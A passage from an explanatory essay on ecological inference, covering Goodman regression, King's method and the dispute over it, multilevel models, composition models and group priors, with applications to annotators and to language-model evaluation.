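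In the 1968 US presidential election, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties with more Black residents. An analyst using a naive regression on the county results would wrongly infer that Black voters favoured him. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for Wallace. White voters were more likely to support him where they had more Black neighbours. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, so the same method would have given the right direction by chance.

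A rival method, the neighbourhood model, assumes that different kinds of people in the same unit behave alike. It estimates the experts' rate at 74%. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that at least one of the two methods must give the wrong difference between the two groups if the groups differ overall.

Elzayn and colleagues suggest assuming only the direction of the differences. If experts are more cautious than laypeople in the same batch, and both groups are more cautious in batches with more experts, the experts' rate lies between the two estimates, 74% and 87.5%. This assumption would fail with the stricter instructions, because laypeople were more cautious than experts within each batch. The true rate of 70% is outside the range.

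They used the approach to estimate Covid-19 vaccination rates by party from data on 3,115 US counties. The estimates were 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than the range from arithmetic alone. About a million individual health records, linked to voter registration, supported the assumed direction. That seems a sensible use of an individual sample too unrepresentative to answer the main question by itself.

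*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) instead allows each group's behaviour to vary linearly with the group's share. In real datasets that met its conditions, this narrowed the Duncan–Davis range by about 45% on average, and the narrower range still contained the true value more than 97% of the time.

The political scientist Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* is the best-known attempt at a single answer. King's method treats each unit's two rates, one per group, as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. It estimates that distribution from all the units, then combines it with each unit's own total, so every estimate stays within the Duncan–Davis limits. King argued that rates usually cluster around a single value because administrative areas tend to bring similar people together. That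 may be true, but the main worry is that the rates vary with the make-up of the area, which his argument doesn't address. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's basic model relies on the same condition as Goodman's regression.

Freedman, Klein and colleagues tested King's method on data with known true values in *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), a review that first appeared in 1998. The method's estimates were far off, no better than those of ecological regression and worse than those of the neighbourhood model. Its diagnostics, which are meant to warn users when the method fails, were also unreliable.

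King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood the method, the earlier literature and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data. According to *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method* by McCue (1999), who also criticizes King, the reviewers answered that King had refused first. In *Rejoinder to King*, Freedman, Klein and colleagues (2012) accept that the method works when its assumptions hold, but object that a user can't tell from the diagnostics whether they hold.

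Newer tests mostly support the critics. Kuriwaki and McCartan used records of 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, which give each person's race and party. The share registered as Democrats was 54 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters, but King's method put the gap at 72 points. All four methods they tried overestimated the gap, including one that accounted for income, education and distance from a city. Black voters in precincts with many Black residents were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts had the most influence on the fitted line. Every method still got the direction of the gap right, which is sometimes enough for a researcher's purpose.

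In a Wisconsin congressional district, a simple regression implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had backed the Republican candidate for the House. That figure is impossible, so readers can tell that something is wrong. A method that forces estimates to fall between 0% and 100% may still produce the same error, but it will be harder to notice.

### Multilevel models

If researchers have individual records and know which group each person belongs to, they can estimate both levels together. A simple multilevel model for person $i$ in group $g$ is:

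$$y_{ig}=a+b_W(x_{ig}-\bar x_g)+b_B\,\bar x_g+u_g+\varepsilon_{ig}$$

The coefficient $b_W$ describes how $y$ changes with $x$ among people in the same group, and $b_B$ describes how a group's average $y$ changes with its average $x$. The term $u_g$ covers other differences between groups, and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ covers the remaining differences between people in the same group. For the nine points used earlier to illustrate Robinson's formula, $b_W$ is −1 and $b_B$ is +1. An ordinary regression that ignored the groups would give a slope of 0.6, which is neither the within-group slope nor the between-group slope.

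In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) applied a multilevel model to the 1930 census data, predicting illiteracy from each person's race and birthplace and from whether their state had Jim Crow laws, which segregated its schools. The states' racial and immigrant make-up couldn't account for the large differences in illiteracy between them. Once the model allowed for those differences, the association between race and illiteracy across individuals became considerably weaker. Illiteracy was higher in Jim Crow states, especially among Black residents, though white residents were affected too, according to Harvard Medical School's account of the study.

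Robinson's individual correlation of 0.203 was therefore correct but easy to misread. Someone with only the individual data could take it for a fact about Black Americans, when part of it reflected the schools that states provided. Subramanian and colleagues call this the individualistic fallacy and conclude that researchers need to analyze both levels. Robinson could have noticed the problem, because the census volume printed illiteracy rates by state two pages after the table used for the correlation.

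The same mistake is possible with annotators. Suppose those under 30 accept blunt answers more often, but most of them work for a contractor whose guidelines permit bluntness. If the individual records left out the contractor's name, the effect of the guidelines would look like an effect of age. A model that groups annotators by contractor could separate the two effects, provided that each contractor employed people of different ages.

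Multilevel models separate associations by level, but they don't by themselves establish causes. Jim Crow states were also poorer and more rural, for instance, so the estimated effect of the laws may partly reflect those differences. Multilevel models also need enough groups. An evaluator who gives each of eight language models 10,000 prompts can estimate $b_W$ precisely, but has only eight cases from which to learn how language models differ.

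### The same construct at two levels

All these methods assume that the property makes sense at both levels. In a 1998 paper on composition models, the organisational psychologist David Chan set out five ways to build a group property from individual ones, each of which requires different evidence.

| Type | What the group's score means | What researchers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
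| Additive | The sum or average of members' scores | Nothing about agreement | Errors per million chatbot conversations |
| Direct consensus | A view that members share | Members agree | Annotators' verdict that an answer is harmful |
| Referent-shift consensus | A shared view about the group, not about oneself | Members agree about the group | Residents' ratings of what most people in their town would accept |
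| Dispersion | How much members differ | Members don't form separate camps that one figure for the spread would hide | How divided annotators are over an answer |
| Process | A mechanism in the group that parallels one in individuals | Each part of the mechanism has a counterpart | A team of agents that corrects its plans as a single agent does |

The type matters because an average can be a valid additive score even when it doesn't reflect a consensus. One common index of agreement compares the variance of people's answers with the variance that random answering would produce, which is 2 on a five-point scale. If five annotators answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the variance is 0.2 and the index is 1 − 0.2/2, or 0.9. Researchers often require at least 0.7. In the earlier example of a country split evenly between answers of 1 and 5, the variance is 4 and the index is −1. The country's average of 3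 is a correct additive score, but it doesn't represent a shared attitude. The claim "Humans prefer answer A", when based on 53.6% of choices, makes the same mistake by presenting a narrow majority as a shared preference.

When a construct rests on several questions, researchers can also test whether the questions fit together in the same way at both levels. Suppose person $i$ in country $g$ answers question $j$ according to a trait $\theta$, with intercept $\tau_j$ and loading $\lambda_j$. Averaging over many people removes the noise:

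$$x_{ijg}=\tau_j+\lambda_j\theta_{ig}+\varepsilon_{ijg}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar x_{jg}\approx\tau_j+\lambda_j\bar\theta_g$$

If the intercepts and loadings are the same in every country, the country averages follow the same factor structure as the individual answers. Researchers therefore check in stages whether the same questions belong to the same factor, then whether the loadings are equal, then whether the intercepts are equal. Intercepts matter most for comparing averages. If people in one country answer a question half a point higher than equally trusting people elsewhere, perhaps because of its translation, the country will look more trusting than it is, however many people are surveyed.

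Political scientists disagree about whether national scores must pass such tests. In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods examined the value dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. They found that individuals' answers were comparable only across a limited set of countries, mostly rich democracies, and doubted that the scores could support worldwide comparisons.

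Welzel and Inglehart replied the same year that this test assesses validity at the wrong level. They argued that a national average can be meaningful even if its components don't correlate among individuals in every country, and that the proper test is whether the average correlates with other national characteristics, such as democracy, as theory predicts. This is a reasonable defence of an additive score. But these correlations aren't conclusive, because a bias in how people answer could vary with a country's wealth or schooling and produce some of them.

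Neither position supports placing a language model on the map. If Alemán and Woods are right, many of the human reference points aren't comparable with one another. If Welzel and Inglehart are right, the scores are valid as properties of nations, but the correlations that justify them aren't evidence about any single respondent.

### Group averages as first guesses

A group's average can be a legitimate guess about a member when nothing else is known. The accuracy of that guess depends on how much the group overlaps with other groups.

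Suppose laypeople's preference for caution averages 50 on a 100-point scale and experts' averages 56, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. Large samples would make the six-point gap clear. Yet if the scores are normally distributed, a random expert scores higher than a random layperson only 61% of the time. With equal numbers of each, guessing the overall average of 53 for everyone gives a typical error of 15.3 points. Guessing each person's group average instead reduces it to 15.

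Individual evidence should take over as it accumulates. Let $\mu$ be the group's mean, $\tau^2$ the variance between its members, and $\bar x$ the average of $n$ independent measurements of one member, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate is:

$$\hat\theta=w\bar x+(1-w)\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Statisticians call the group's distribution a prior. King's method uses the same idea when it updates an overall distribution with each area's total.

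Suppose a single measurement also has a standard deviation of 15, and somebody's measurements average 80.

| Measurements | Weight on the person's own data | Estimate for a layperson | Estimate for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 65 | 68 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 77 | 77.6 |

After nine measurements, the person's group changes the estimate by only 0.6 points. If a chatbot still adjusts its advice to a user's nationality after a long conversation about the user's own views, it is probably giving nationality too much weight.

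The formula applies only if the individual belongs to the group and nobody selected it for being unusual. A language model isn't a citizen or an annotator, so averages for citizens or annotators are poor priors for it. Earlier versions of the same model are a better reference group, since a new version may well refuse requests about as often as the last one did. But a large change in training can make even that estimate useless, and testing the new version usually takes little effort. The tests should use varied prompts, not repeated runs of one prompt.

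### Questions to ask of a cross-level claim

1. What exactly is the claim about: the weights, one conversation, a persona, a distribution of answers, a set of models, or people?
2. What counted as one case in the data, and how many independent cases were there?
3. Does the AI system belong to the population that the researchers measured?
4. Does the property exist at both levels, and is the group's score a sum, a consensus, a spread or something else?
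5. What range of answers do the totals allow without any further assumptions?
6. Which assumption narrows that range, and what evidence supports it?
7. Could someone test the system, person or group directly instead?
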